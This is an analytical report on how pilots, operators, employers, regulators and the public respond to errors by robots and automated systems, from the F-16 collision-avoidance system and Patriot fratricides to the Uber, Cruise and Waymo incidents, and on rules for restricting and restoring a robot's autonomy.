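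Not all of this is strictly forgiveness. Someone who decides that she pressed the wrong button no longer blames the machine, so she has nothing to forgive. Someone who keeps a faulty phone because it is still useful is relying on it, but may still be annoyed. Accepting that all machines have flaws comes closest to forgiveness, because the person still recognises the error as the machine's. But Nimrod's examples are phones, apps and other devices, whose errors mostly waste time. The same weighing of benefits against errors could lead people to reject a robot that could crush a hand.

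Polls suggest that acceptance depends heavily on the job. *People are warming up to robots at work* (Hale, 2026) reports growing support for robots in the workplace, with differences by age and region. Most people still don't want a robot to care for them and are unwilling to have robots in hospitals or schools, and confidence is low for jobs that need empathy. These findings don't show how much error people will tolerate in each place, because people also accept or reject robots for reasons unrelated to error. Someone may object to a care robot that never makes a mistake because she wants human company, yet welcome a warehouse robot that drops boxes because she will never be near it.

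### What people demand and what they do

People often behave more tolerantly than their survey answers suggest. Participants in the evacuation experiments followed robots they had just seen get lost, and most of those who saw a robot arm fail in the betting experiment soon bet on it again. Experience can also improve people's attitudes toward automation. Liu and colleagues gave 300 people a ride in a partly automated car, and SRA reports that their trust rose and their negative feelings fell.

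But none of these people had agreed to accept a particular level of risk. Someone who follows a robot through smoke has perhaps half a minute to decide and can't ask how often it fails. The passengers trusted the car more after riding in it, but this doesn't show how they would have reacted to an error during the ride. It also doesn't show that their earlier caution was wrong, since one uneventful trip is very little evidence about the risk of a fatal crash.

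Awad and colleagues point out that the large gaps researchers have found between hypothetical and real responses are mostly in what people say they would do themselves. Judgements about other people's conduct may be more reliable. If so, blame vignettes are a better guide to what a jury will think than safety surveys are to whether people will get into a self-driving car. Vignettes are still an imperfect guide, because jurors see photographs, hear from the victim's family and argue with one another, while each vignette participant reads a few sentences alone.

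Behaviour can also be a poor guide to what people would accept if they had a choice. A worker may use a robot arm every day because she would lose her job if she refused, yet she might say in an anonymous survey that she wants it to be ten times safer. Anyone deciding whether to keep the robot would then learn more about her wishes from the survey than from her behaviour, and more about the risk from test results.

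## Deployed systems: what operators, regulators and the public did after errors

Once a system is in use at work or on the road, people can respond to its errors in ways that no experiment allows. For example, pilots can switch it off, and regulators can take it out of service. Some of the best evidence on how professionals respond comes from a system in American F-16 fighters that takes control from the pilot.

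### Fighter pilots and the ground-collision system

Three quarters of deaths in F-16s happen when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, according to the US Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. The pilot may have become disoriented or passed out from the force of a turn. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes Auto-GCAS, a system designed to prevent these crashes. When it detects an imminent collision, it levels the wings, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and returns control to the pilot. Earlier systems only sounded a warning, which an unconscious pilot could not act on.

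ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation to air-safety investigators, reports that pilots met the idea with "fierce resistance". Pilots can turn the system off, so it can save lives only if they accept it. The engineers therefore gave first priority to doing no harm to the pilot or aircraft, second to keeping out of the pilot's way, and third to avoiding the ground.

The pilots' main worry was nuisance activations, in which the system pulls up when they have the situation under control. To find out how late it would have to act, the engineers had pilots fly towards terrain and pull up when they reached their own limit of comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The time the system has to act, called the "nuisance budget", runs from the point where a pull-up stops being a nuisance to the last point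 where it can still clear the ground. Two arrows on the pilot's display move together as a collision approaches, so that an activation doesn't come as a surprise.

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. The second reason was its reliability, since it was meant to prevent up to 98% of past crashes of this kind. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) cites one pilot's prediction that a single mistake would probably make pilots switch the system off.

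Operational pilots were more patient. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarises three years of research with F-16 pilots, which began in 2015, soon after the system entered service.

| Year | Surveyed | Interviewed | Trust | Had experienced an activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | Highly variable, "moderate at best" | About 10% |
| 2 | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | About 20% |
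| 3 | 77 | 103 | Very high and universal | About 34% |

In Auto-GCAS's first year, the system made many errors, few pilots understood it, and some units flew with it off. The effect of an error on trust depended on what pilots thought had caused it. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) found that pilots attributed faults to hardware problems and that activations had not hurt the system's reputation. This fits attribution theory, because a bad component in one aircraft is little reason to distrust the same software in another.

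The turning point was a video of the system saving a student pilot. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes the recording, which shows the fourth confirmed save. According to Fighter Sweep, a website for aviation enthusiasts, the student's instructor called "2 recover!" three times as the aircraft dived, and the system pulled up at 8,760 feet, at 652 knots. The aircraft was losing about 1,000 feet a second, so it was less than nine seconds from the ground. Lyons found that by the third year the video had become "kind of legendary".

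A save is persuasive because it is obvious what would otherwise have happened. But the 12 saves that Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, counts on its *Auto GCAS* page are weak evidence for the 98% figure. Even if the system had faced exactly 12 emergencies and succeeded in all of them, that would only rule out failure rates above about 22%. Tests and analysis of past crashes are less memorable than a video, but the case for the 98% figure has to rest on them.

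Even in the third year, most pilots had never felt the system act. They trusted it because of what it had done for others, and because many had practised its recovery manoeuvre by triggering it themselves. Trust kept rising even after a new type of nuisance activation appeared in the second year. By the third year, pilots could predict and override these activations, and they knew a fix was coming. Lyons's team had been passing its findings to the engineers, so the pilots' trust was partly in people they could see dealing with complaints.

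The rise in trust may be smaller than it looks, because fewer pilots took part each year. If those who disliked the system dropped out, average trust would have risen even if no individual pilot's trust had changed. Very high trust also has dangers. Lyons and colleagues worry that pilots might use the arrows to fly closer to the ground than they used to. Ho and colleagues also thought the arrows could change how pilots fly, whereas the system's designers had assumed that pilots would fly as before.

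### Patriot batteries in 2003

The US Army's Patriot system shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces these deaths to the way the Army came to use the system's automatic mode. In this mode, Patriot fires unless an operator stops it, whereas in semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise firing. Engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, and it was poorly suited to the crowded air lower down. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told crews not to use the automatic mode. But after the 1991 Gulf War, in which Patriot engaged Iraqi missiles automatically, the Army grew confident in it. The Army also gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people.

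In the first incident, Patriot classified the Tornado as a radar-homing missile, and the crew fired in self-defence. Commanders wanted targets checked again before any more shots, so they had units put their launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare. Because the precaution adopted after the first error had left the system in automatic mode, the order caused the first available launcher to fire. There was no ballistic missile to intercept, and the interceptor homed in on the F-18.

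Hawley had warned the Army about such failures in 1992, so he has some stake in this account. But the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, also concluded that the Army had trained operators "to trust the system's software". It also blamed the electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft, which performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the weak links between Patriot units and the rest of the air defences. Crews that trusted the software less might have held their fire, though they might not have had to decide at all if the identification system had worked.

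The crews could not have learned from their own experience that Patriot might fire on friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and the board thought the roughly 60 Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Two wrong shots in two million observations would be an error rate of one in a million. All but one or two of the units shot down no friendly aircraft during the war, so their record would have seemed to justify complete trust. Yet Patriot fired on only 11 targets, and two of them were friendly aircraft. The other nine were enemy missiles. Patriot almost certainly stopped all nine, and the board called its missile defence a substantial success.

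The Air Force, which controls Patriot's operations, responded to the second incident by withdrawing the units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Patriot did not fire again during the invasion, and the Air Force still had to approve every shot when Hawley wrote in 2017. No more ballistic missiles came. If they had, there would often have been too little time to get permission, and people could have died because of the restriction.

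An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because in both incidents the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The Army also accepted that the system could be wrong, added checks on decisions to fire, and taught trainees to question the system's target classifications. But it did not lengthen training much, and similar incidents still happened in tests when crews met situations they had not practised.

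The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control. Hawley doubts that operators can use it reliably, because people are bad at watching for rare failures. A general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Success stories raised trust in both Patriot and the F-16 system. One important difference is that the F-16's engineers had spent years working out what would happen if their system acted when it shouldn't. Another is that an F-16 pilot who trusts the system too much endangers mainly herself, which gives her a strong reason to be critical, while a Patriot crew that does so endangers pilots rather than itself.

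### Crews that keep the robot under manual control

Some organisations avoid this problem by giving their robots no authority. KHG, which the German nuclear industry set up in 1977 to respond to accidents, uses robots to measure radiation, handle contaminated material and work where people cannot safely go. People steer all of them remotely, and none has autonomous functions. Chiou, Epsimos and colleagues (2022), in *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response*, describe a five-day exercise in which robotics researchers trained as KHG operators. Chiou and colleagues found that KHG cared most about robots that would run reliably around the clock, and that emergency crews were wary of technology that had not been thoroughly tested.

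Manual control also has drawbacks. In the main task, a trainee drove a robot through a door, picked up a mock radioactive object the size of a battery and sealed it in a container. This took about 65 minutes on average, and two of the three trainees needed help from a person standing near the robot, which might not be possible in a real accident. Professional operators would presumably do better, but the researchers found that the strain of watching several cameras while steering was the main limit on performance. They suggest adding autonomy gradually, with a person able to take over, much as Webb and Hunt propose. An organisation that rejects autonomy to avoid a robot's errors may get operator errors instead, so it should compare the two.

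KHG was cautious before any autonomous robot had failed it, so its caution doesn't show how the crews would react to an error. *Understanding Is Key*, a study of British railway signallers who work with an automatic route-setting system, gives a better idea of how professionals treat automation with a known weakness. The signallers agreed that the system worked well on normal days and badly during disruption, and most thought it less competent than themselves. Their overall trust was neutral, yet they did not turn it off completely. They may have learned when to rely on it and when to take over. However, the system helps least during disruption, when signallers are busiest.

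Workers can only adjust their reliance like this if they notice when something is wrong. *How to achieve human-centered automation* (Legler and Bullinger, 2025) tested this in a model factory, where 48 people, mostly students, worked beside a large industrial robot. The robot held a car's front axle carrier while each participant raised or lowered it with hand gestures and then attached eight strips of tape. In some rounds, a hidden experimenter made the arm jerk in the wrong direction for about ten seconds. The researchers had told participants to stop and move to a safe area if anything seemed abnormal, and that faster work would earn more money.

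Half the participants had no information about the robot's state. They ignored 47% of the first failures and 42% of the second, starting to attach tape while the arm was still moving. The other half, who had lights that turned orange during a failure and a screen that explained it, ignored 5% and 3%.

Trust stayed high in the group without the lights but fell in the group with them. Legler and Bullinger had expected the lights to raise trust, but the lights seem to have made people realise that the robot was failing. Some people in the group without them may have thought they were making the gesture badly. A manager who saw only the trust ratings would have preferred the robot without the lights, although people behaved far more dangerously around it. The lights did not make people noticeably less willing to use the robot in future.

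This was an experiment, and only about a quarter of the participants had ever worked in production. Experienced workers might recognise a malfunction without a light, or might have learned to keep working despite one to keep up with the line. But the promise of more money for speed resembles a real pressure on factory workers.

### The Uber test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over if the car made an error. The main official account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

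The car was travelling at 43 mph when its sensors detected Herzberg about six seconds before the crash, but it did not identify her as a person, according to Streetsblog USA's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018). She was then about 115 metres away, more than four times the distance the car needed to stop if it braked hard. Investigation documents summarised by Fortune (2019) showed that Uber had not programmed the car to recognise and react to people crossing outside a crosswalk.

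The system detected the need for emergency braking only 1.3 seconds before the crash, too late to stop. If the car had braked hard at once, at 7 metres per second squared, it would have hit her at roughly 10 mph. It hit her at 39 mph because Uber had disabled emergency braking for times when the computer was driving.

Uber had disabled automatic emergency braking because a car that brakes for no reason is annoying and can be dangerous, and it relied on the operator to step in. The F-16 engineers faced the same problem, but they kept their system on and measured how late it had to act to avoid being a nuisance.

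The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking down towards her phone. She looked back at the road about a second before the crash and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it, according to the NTSB. In *Death By Uber 4*, the psychologist Marc Green stresses that the car had already completed the same test route 72 times, and he calls the resulting loss of vigilance inevitable. Uber had also recently cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

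The NTSB voted 3–0 that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment among the contributing factors. Yet its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the crash the last link in a long chain of decisions by an organisation that did not put safety first (quoted in Insurance Journal, *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car*, 2019). Green finds it inexplicable that the board then named the operator as the cause and Uber only as a contributor.

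In 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber, but a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Her case has become a standard example of a moral crumple zone, though an imperfect one, because an attentive driver might have braked in the several seconds available. Still, Uber had given her a job that people are known to do badly and had removed the safeguard that could have made up for it.

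Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash. The suspension applied only to Uber, and other companies went on testing in the state. Uber stopped testing in every city, resumed on a small scale that December, and sold its self-driving division two years later. ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack* reports that the NTSB recommended requiring all companies to submit a safety assessment to NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, before testing on public roads.

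### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her, as a human driver might have done.

The clearest error came afterwards. The taxi stopped, wrongly identified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, as it would after a minor collision. The woman was underneath, and the taxi dragged her about 20 feet at roughly 7 mph before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries. Pulling over is usually right after a crash, so in Reason's terms this was a mistake rather than a slip.

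Cruise's staff met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day and showed them a video, but did not mention the dragging. The DMV said it had seen footage only up to the first stop, while Cruise said it had played the whole recording. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that staff had meant to rely on the video to disclose the dragging, and that a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing all of it. The firm blamed bad leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Cruise had also told journalists about the hit-and-run driver but left out what its own car did next.

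The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It gave two main reasons: the cars were not safe for public operation, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Two days later, Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide. Later official responses are easier to attribute to one reason or the other.

| Response | Mainly to the error | Mainly to how Cruise reported it |
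|---|---|---|
| DMV suspends permits, October 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Cruise recalls 950 cars to change their software, November 2023 | Yes | |
| California's utilities commission fines Cruise $112,500, June 2024 | | Yes |
| NHTSA fines Cruise $1.5 million, September 2024 | | Yes |
| Cruise admits to filing a false report and pays a $500,000 criminal fine, November 2024 | | Yes |

All three fines were for what Cruise told officials or failed to tell them. The error itself led to a recall that repaired the software, but not to a penalty.

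Cruise might have lost its permits even if it had been open about the dragging. The DMV let the taxis run for three weeks and acted only after it had obtained the full video, but it learned of both the dragging and the omission from that video, so the timing does not show whether the dragging alone would have led to a suspension. San Francisco officials had also been complaining for months about driverless cars blocking fire engines, and in August the DMV had already told Cruise to halve its fleet after a crash with a fire engine.

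Leaving out the worst part of the crash offended regulators and gave them reason to doubt the company's account of every other crash. Regulators who depend on a company for information about rare failures have to judge the company's honesty as well as the safety of its cars.

General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money the service would need. It had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. The collision clearly hurt the business, but General Motors might have closed it anyway because it was losing so much money.

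### Robotaxis in 2025 and 2026

Waymo, Google's sister company, became the main American robotaxi operator after Cruise stopped operating. Its errors have mostly led to recalls and investigations while the service kept running. In May 2025, it recalled about 1,200 cars over minor collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. A robotaxi recall usually means that the company sends new software to the whole fleet, which it can do without taking any cars out of service.

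Later that year, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off, which is illegal in the United States. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted about 20 such cases and asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at the start and end of the school day. Waymo declined, but issued a recall in December. According to the district, several violations happened after Waymo had tried to fix the software.

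No child was hurt in those cases. The district had tolerated the cars until it learned that a supposed repair had not worked. Tabatabaei and colleagues described a similar loss of trust in the laboratory when a robot promised to improve and then failed again. Besides being disappointed, the district had good reason to lose trust, because each new violation was evidence that Waymo did not yet understand the fault.

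In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph and that the company had contacted NHTSA the same day. NHTSA opened an investigation, but the service continued, whereas Cruise's was suspended. Waymo appears to have disclosed its crash more promptly than Cruise did, which could explain the milder response. Other possible explanations are that the child was much less badly hurt, the car did not drag anyone, and Waymo had a longer record for regulators to consider.

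Passengers did not abandon Waymo either. Its paid rides rose from about 250,000 a week in April 2025 to more than 400,000 in early 2026. Waymo also expanded into new areas during this period, so some people may have stopped riding even though the total grew. The growth shows that enough people accept the risk to fill the cars, but it doesn't measure approval among the wider public, including pedestrians and schoolchildren who are exposed to the risk even if they never ride.

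### Public opinion before and after a crash

The American motoring organisation AAA regularly asks people whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. The share who said yes rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in spring 2018, just after the fatal Uber crash, and was still 71% in early 2019. On the face of it, the crash made about another tenth of the country afraid, and the effect lasted.

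Figures from the years around the Cruise collision are another reason for caution. Fear was 68% in January 2023 and 66% in January 2024, three months after the collision, a change that could be chance. It fell to 61% in early 2025. The largest recent jump, from 55% to 68%, came between early 2022 and early 2023, before the Cruise collision and without a crash of similar prominence. If fear can rise by 13 points without an obvious trigger, the 10-point rise after the Uber crash might also have had other causes. For example, a Tesla driver using the company's driver-assistance system died in California five days after Herzberg, and news coverage often discussed the two crashes together.

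There is no unaffected group to compare against, because the whole country heard about both. Researchers could get closer to an answer by tracking weekly robotaxi use in a city where a crash has just happened and in similar cities served by the same company. Even then, they would learn only about errors that became news.

Most errors, such as a driverless taxi hesitating at a junction or an F-16 pulling up a moment too soon, never lead to an investigation report, and regulators usually have no occasion to respond. The best-documented cases are on record because someone died or a company concealed something. These cases probably make official responses look harsher than they usually are, and it is hard to tell which part of a disaster people were responding to. The F-16 research is valuable partly because Lyons's team kept asking pilots about the system in ordinary years, including the many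 pilots for whom it had never activated.

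## How organisations decide whether a robot that has erred may go on working

If a robot arm drops a part and breaks a worker's toe, three separate decisions determine whether the arm goes on working, though people tend to call all of them "acceptance".

| Who decides | What they decide | Whom it affects | Evidence that helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worker | Whether to hand the arm the next part | Mostly herself | What she has seen the arm do and what others tell her about it |
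| Her employer | Whether the arm may do this job on this line | Everyone who works near it | Inspections, logs and tests |
| A regulator | Whether companies may sell or use robots of this design | Everyone near any of them, including people who had no say | Safety analysis and accident data from the whole fleet |

Forgiveness matters most to the worker's own decision about whether to keep using the robot. If she never forgives the arm, she may place every part by hand, and her employer's machine will go unused.

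A worker's forgiveness is weak evidence that a robot arm is safe, because it can return when nothing about the robot has improved. In the construction experiment, a sad face and an apology restored some of the lost trust. A crew may also go back to an arm because it now grips better, so the employer should ask what they have seen it do, which is more useful than knowing that they feel fine about it.

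Hobbs and colleagues rate autonomous spacecraft on separate nine-level scales for trust and readiness. Readiness rises as a system passes harder tests in more realistic conditions. Trust rises as more people find the system acceptable and understandable, from its designer at level 1 to the whole community of operators at level 9. They describe high trust with low readiness as overconfidence. When a crew forgives a faulty robotic arm, the arm's trust level rises but its readiness level stays the same.

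Permission can also be much narrower than a general approval of the robot. Eide and Holt (2026) propose in *ARC* that each permission cover one robot, one type of task and one site. A robot arm with permission to place steel brackets would need separate permission to handle glass, even if it were fully able to do so. *ARC* is a proposal from a company, Wybe Labs, and has no legal force.

### Making the robot safe and finding the cause

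After an error, the arm needs to reach a safe state, which may not mean stopping where it is. Cutting its power could release a heavy part. *Physical AI (2026)* gives the example of a legged robot that falls because it freezes mid-stride. In the follow-up proposal *ARC-2*, Eide and Holt (2026) consider a robot moving a patient from a bed to a wheelchair. They would have it slow down, bring the patient to a supported position and ask a qualified person to take over. If nobody did so in time, it would make a controlled stop. A normally safe movement can also be wrong, as when the Cruise taxi pulled over with a woman underneath.

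After an error, someone has to decide when the robot arm may move again. The European Union's *Directive 2009/104/EC* (2009), which sets employers' duties for work equipment, requires a deliberate human action to restart a machine after a stop, unless the restart endangers nobody. Some robots may resume automatically after a routine stop, such as when a worker steps into the arm's path and out again, but automatic restart would be a poor rule after an injury. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends resuming only when someone has resolved the problem and renewed the robot's authority to act.

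The employer also needs a record of what happened. The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires manufacturers to enable a five-year log of the safety software installed on a machine and, for machines whose behaviour can evolve, a year of data on their safety decisions. These records are only for showing regulators that the machine complies, so an employer that wants to learn from ordinary errors should keep its own log. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control (2026)* suggests that robots should log every run and give likely reasons for any failure. Investigators should check those reasons, since they may be based on data from a faulty sensor.

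Finding the cause of an error can be difficult even when the error is obvious. In *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction*, Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin (2026) discuss robots in nuclear gloveboxes, which are sealed cabinets for handling radioactive material. A robot that grips a sharp object badly could tear its protective sleeve. The bad grip might come from poor lighting, a blocked camera, a failing motor or a remote operator's mistake. Noise in the motor may need only a small correction, but a failed motor needs repair or replacement.

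The 2009 directive requires a competent person to carry out a special inspection after an accident or modification that could make equipment unsafe, and the employer must keep the results for the authorities. A broken toe could therefore lead to two inspections, one after the accident and one after the repair. Webb and Hunt would also compare events with the team's written plan to see whether the robot malfunctioned, someone stepped outside their role, or everyone followed a bad plan.

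The cause of the error determines how many other robots the employer should worry about. A worn gripper is a reason to check other arms of a similar age, while a software fault is a reason to restrict every arm with the same version, at every site. The Machinery Regulation requires each machine to identify its safety software, which helps the employer find the affected arms. Until investigators know the cause, it makes sense to restrict all the arms that do similar work.

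### Restricting the robot and restoring its autonomy

A restriction can be much milder than withdrawal. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists lower speed, a smaller workspace, constant supervision and a limit to low-risk tasks. Some proposals would impose restrictions automatically. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale (2026)* describes software agents that repair computer networks. If an agent fails too often at one type of problem, the system lowers its level of autonomy for that type. At one of the lower levels, a person must approve each action before the agent takes it. Under this rule, a robot arm might need approval to place each oily part but continue placing dry ones as before.

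Error-count thresholds work well for frequent errors. If a robot arm loses its autonomy when it drops five or more of its last 100 parts, an arm that drops 10% of parts would cross the threshold about 98% of the time, and one that drops 2% about 5% of the time. Waiting for several failures would be unacceptable when they are rare and dangerous. In *ARC*, a single near miss or minor injury suspends the robot's permission, and an injury that needs treatment revokes it.

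It is harder to decide how much new evidence should restore the robot's autonomy. Eide and Holt give example thresholds, which they say are not based on data, for a robot that delivers meals in a care home. The robot would have to work 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, or one in total. A robot whose true intervention rate was four times the limit would still pass about 9% of the time, and one whose rate was exactly at the limit would fail about 26% of the time. This is a reasonable test of everyday competence but a weak test of safety, because 400 hours without an injury rule out only injury rates above about one per 133 hours.

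*Safe-SDL (2026)*, a proposal for automated laboratories, would restore a system's autonomy only after someone had found the root cause of the error and verified the correction. That is sensible, but the paper also suggests that hundreds of successful operations are typically enough to validate a claim of safety. Three hundred successes without a failure would show only that the failure rate is probably below 1%.

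Tests give stronger evidence that a repair worked if they target the known fault. Eide and Holt propose adding every confirmed failure to the tests that a robot must pass before it returns to work. If an arm dropped half of its oily parts before the repair, handling 300 without a drop afterwards would be strong evidence that the repair worked.

A repair can also make old evidence less relevant. Hobbs and colleagues describe one scale for machine-learning systems in which any change to a fully proven system moves it from level 9 back to level 7, where engineers test it again for specific uses. A worker's years of experience with a robot arm should also count for less after a software update, though she may not know about the update.

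*ARC-2* sets out a staged return to work. First a person confirms each important action before the robot carries it out, then there is a supervised trial, and then an audit of the cause and the repair. A robot whose permission was revoked must also pass full certification again. NASA gave its Mars rovers autonomy in a similar way, though not in response to an error. AEGIS, a program that chooses targets for a rover's instruments, did more and more of the planning before its operators let it take a measurement. NASA first sent it to the rover Opportunity in 2009, when the rover had been on Mars for nearly six years, its main mission was over, and a failure would have done less harm.

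Human confirmation is useful only if people are willing to say no. In Holbrook and colleagues' drone experiment, people often deferred to a robot whose advice was random. An employer could test its supervisors by occasionally having the robot propose a wrong action that it will not carry out, even if they approve it.

Several of these proposals make it easier to reduce autonomy than to restore it. In *The Digital Apprentice (2026)*, a software agent automatically loses autonomy in a skill when its work gets worse, but needs both evidence and a person's authorisation to gain it. Eide and Holt defend this asymmetry by arguing that restricting a robot is recoverable, whereas harm from giving it too much authority may not be. Their argument holds if the work can wait, but if people take over and have more accidents than the robot did, the restriction also causes irreversible harm.

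### Errors that nobody reports

An employer can't follow this procedure if it never hears about the error. A crew that is used to a robot arm dropping things may stop reporting it. Suppose an arm has 40 near misses a month and the crew reports half of them. A year later the arm still has 40 near misses a month, but the crew reports only one in ten. The manager sees monthly reports fall from 20 to 4 and wrongly concludes that the arm has become five times safer.

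Strict rules can make crews less likely to report errors. If one near miss suspends the arm, as in *ARC*, a crew that depends on it has a reason not to report it. Eide and Holt acknowledge in *ARC-2* that operators who expect a suspension to be permanent have an incentive to avoid detection instead of fixing the fault. This is plausible, but they offer no data on how often it happens. Their staged return would make crews less reluctant to report, though a crew would still lose the arm for a while.

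Aviation has tried to remove some of the personal risk of reporting safety problems. NASA has collected confidential safety reports from American aviation since 1976, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. These reports are good for finding hazards, but they can't establish how common a hazard is because nobody knows what share of events people report.

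Britain plans something similar for self-driving vehicles. *Beyond the green light*, a summary by the law firm Shoosmiths, describes inspectors who would investigate incidents to learn from them rather than to assign blame, as Britain's air, rail and marine investigators do. Companies could still face fines or lose their authorisation, and the firm's *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on safety* notes criminal penalties for failing to disclose safety data. This combination makes sense because it treats people who report errors leniently and punishes companies that hide them.

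Missing reports can also mislead regulators about a whole class of machines. According to the European Parliament, the EU considers data on accidents and serious "close calls" when it decides which types of machinery belong in its highest-risk category. If crews don't report near misses, a dangerous type may look safe enough to be left out of that category.

An employer can find some of the errors that workers don't report by comparing their reports with the robot's log. If the log lists 40 lost grips and the crew reported four, the crew is leaving out most of them. But asking for a report on every lost grip might not help. Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin warn that people ignore automated reports and false alarms when there are too many.

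### The cost of withdrawing a robot and the cost of keeping it

An organisation can make a mistake by withdrawing a good robot as well as by keeping a bad one. In an invented example, people who place parts by hand cause 5 accidents per million tasks. A robot doing the same job has just had an accident, and nobody knows whether its true rate is 2 or 20 per million.

| Robot's true rate per million tasks | Accidents if it stays | Accidents if people replace it | Cost of the wrong decision |
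|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 more accidents if the employer withdraws it |
| 20 | 20 | 5 | 15 more accidents if the employer keeps it |

Keeping a bad robot leads to five times as many accidents as withdrawing a good one, so to minimise accidents the employer should keep the robot only if the chance that it is bad is below one in six.

Suppose tests before the accident had put the chance that the robot is bad at 10%. One accident in its first 100,000 tasks raises that chance to about 16%, which is just low enough for the employer to keep it. A second accident in those 100,000 tasks would raise the chance to about 65%, and the employer should withdraw the robot. If the robot had instead had only one accident in a million tasks, it would almost certainly be a good one, since a bad robot would have had about 20 by then.

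This calculation doesn't include the crew's forgiveness, which could easily be misleading. A worker who passes the arm 20 parts an hour passes it about 17,600 in six months. Even if the arm is bad, there is about a 70% chance that she will see no accident in that time. She could therefore forgive the arm after six months without an accident, before she has enough evidence to tell whether it is bad.

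The employer can also pause the robots while it investigates, rather than keep them working or withdraw them for good. Suppose a fleet performs 10,000 tasks a day, and people do that work during a five-day investigation. On average, the pause causes 0.15 extra accidents if the robots are good and prevents 0.75 if they are bad. Permanently withdrawing good robots would cause three extra accidents for every million tasks from then on, so a short investigation does little harm by comparison.

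The comparison is fair only if people and robots do the same work. If the arm handles the light parts and people handle the heavy ones, the difference between 2 accidents and 5 may come from the weight of the parts. The accidents should also be equally serious, because a robot that causes fewer bruises but more crushed hands hasn't made the factory safer.

The people who make these decisions also risk different things. Hobbs and colleagues cite a study that lists an operator's personal safety among the things at risk, while a regulator risks its reputation and the public's trust. A regulator may therefore withdraw a robot too quickly, since the public will blame it for an accident involving a machine it approved but not for the accidents people continue to have without one. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to give reasons when it suspends or withdraws a vehicle's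 authorisation, though it provides a faster procedure for urgent cases.

### Human-level safety or a stricter standard

In the table, a robot counts as good enough if it causes fewer accidents than people do. British law sets a similar standard for self-driving vehicles, which must be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver, a stricter test than matching the average driver. The main argument for a human-level standard is that more people would die while robots fell short of a stricter one. If a regulator required robots to be ten times as safe as people, it would reject the robot that causes 2 accidents per million tasks, and people would go on causing 5.

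Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin note that people sometimes quote a human success rate of 95%, but that humans are also good at recovering from their errors. If a person fails 5% of the time and can't recover from 5% of those failures, only 0.25% of tasks go wrong. A robot that also had a 95% success rate but couldn't recover would fail 20 times as often. Their calculation assumes that the cause of the error doesn't also make recovery harder, as poor lighting might.

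Supporters of a stricter standard point out that one fault can repeat across a fleet. Suppose 1,000 arms each handle 160 parts a day for 220 days a year. At 2 accidents per million parts, they cause about 70 accidents a year, compared with 176 if people did the work. A faulty update then raises the rate to 200 per million, adding about 32 accidents a day. If engineers find the fault within a day, the year's total is about 102, still well below the human figure. If they take five days, the total is about 229, and the fault has caused far more accidents than one careless worker could in that time.

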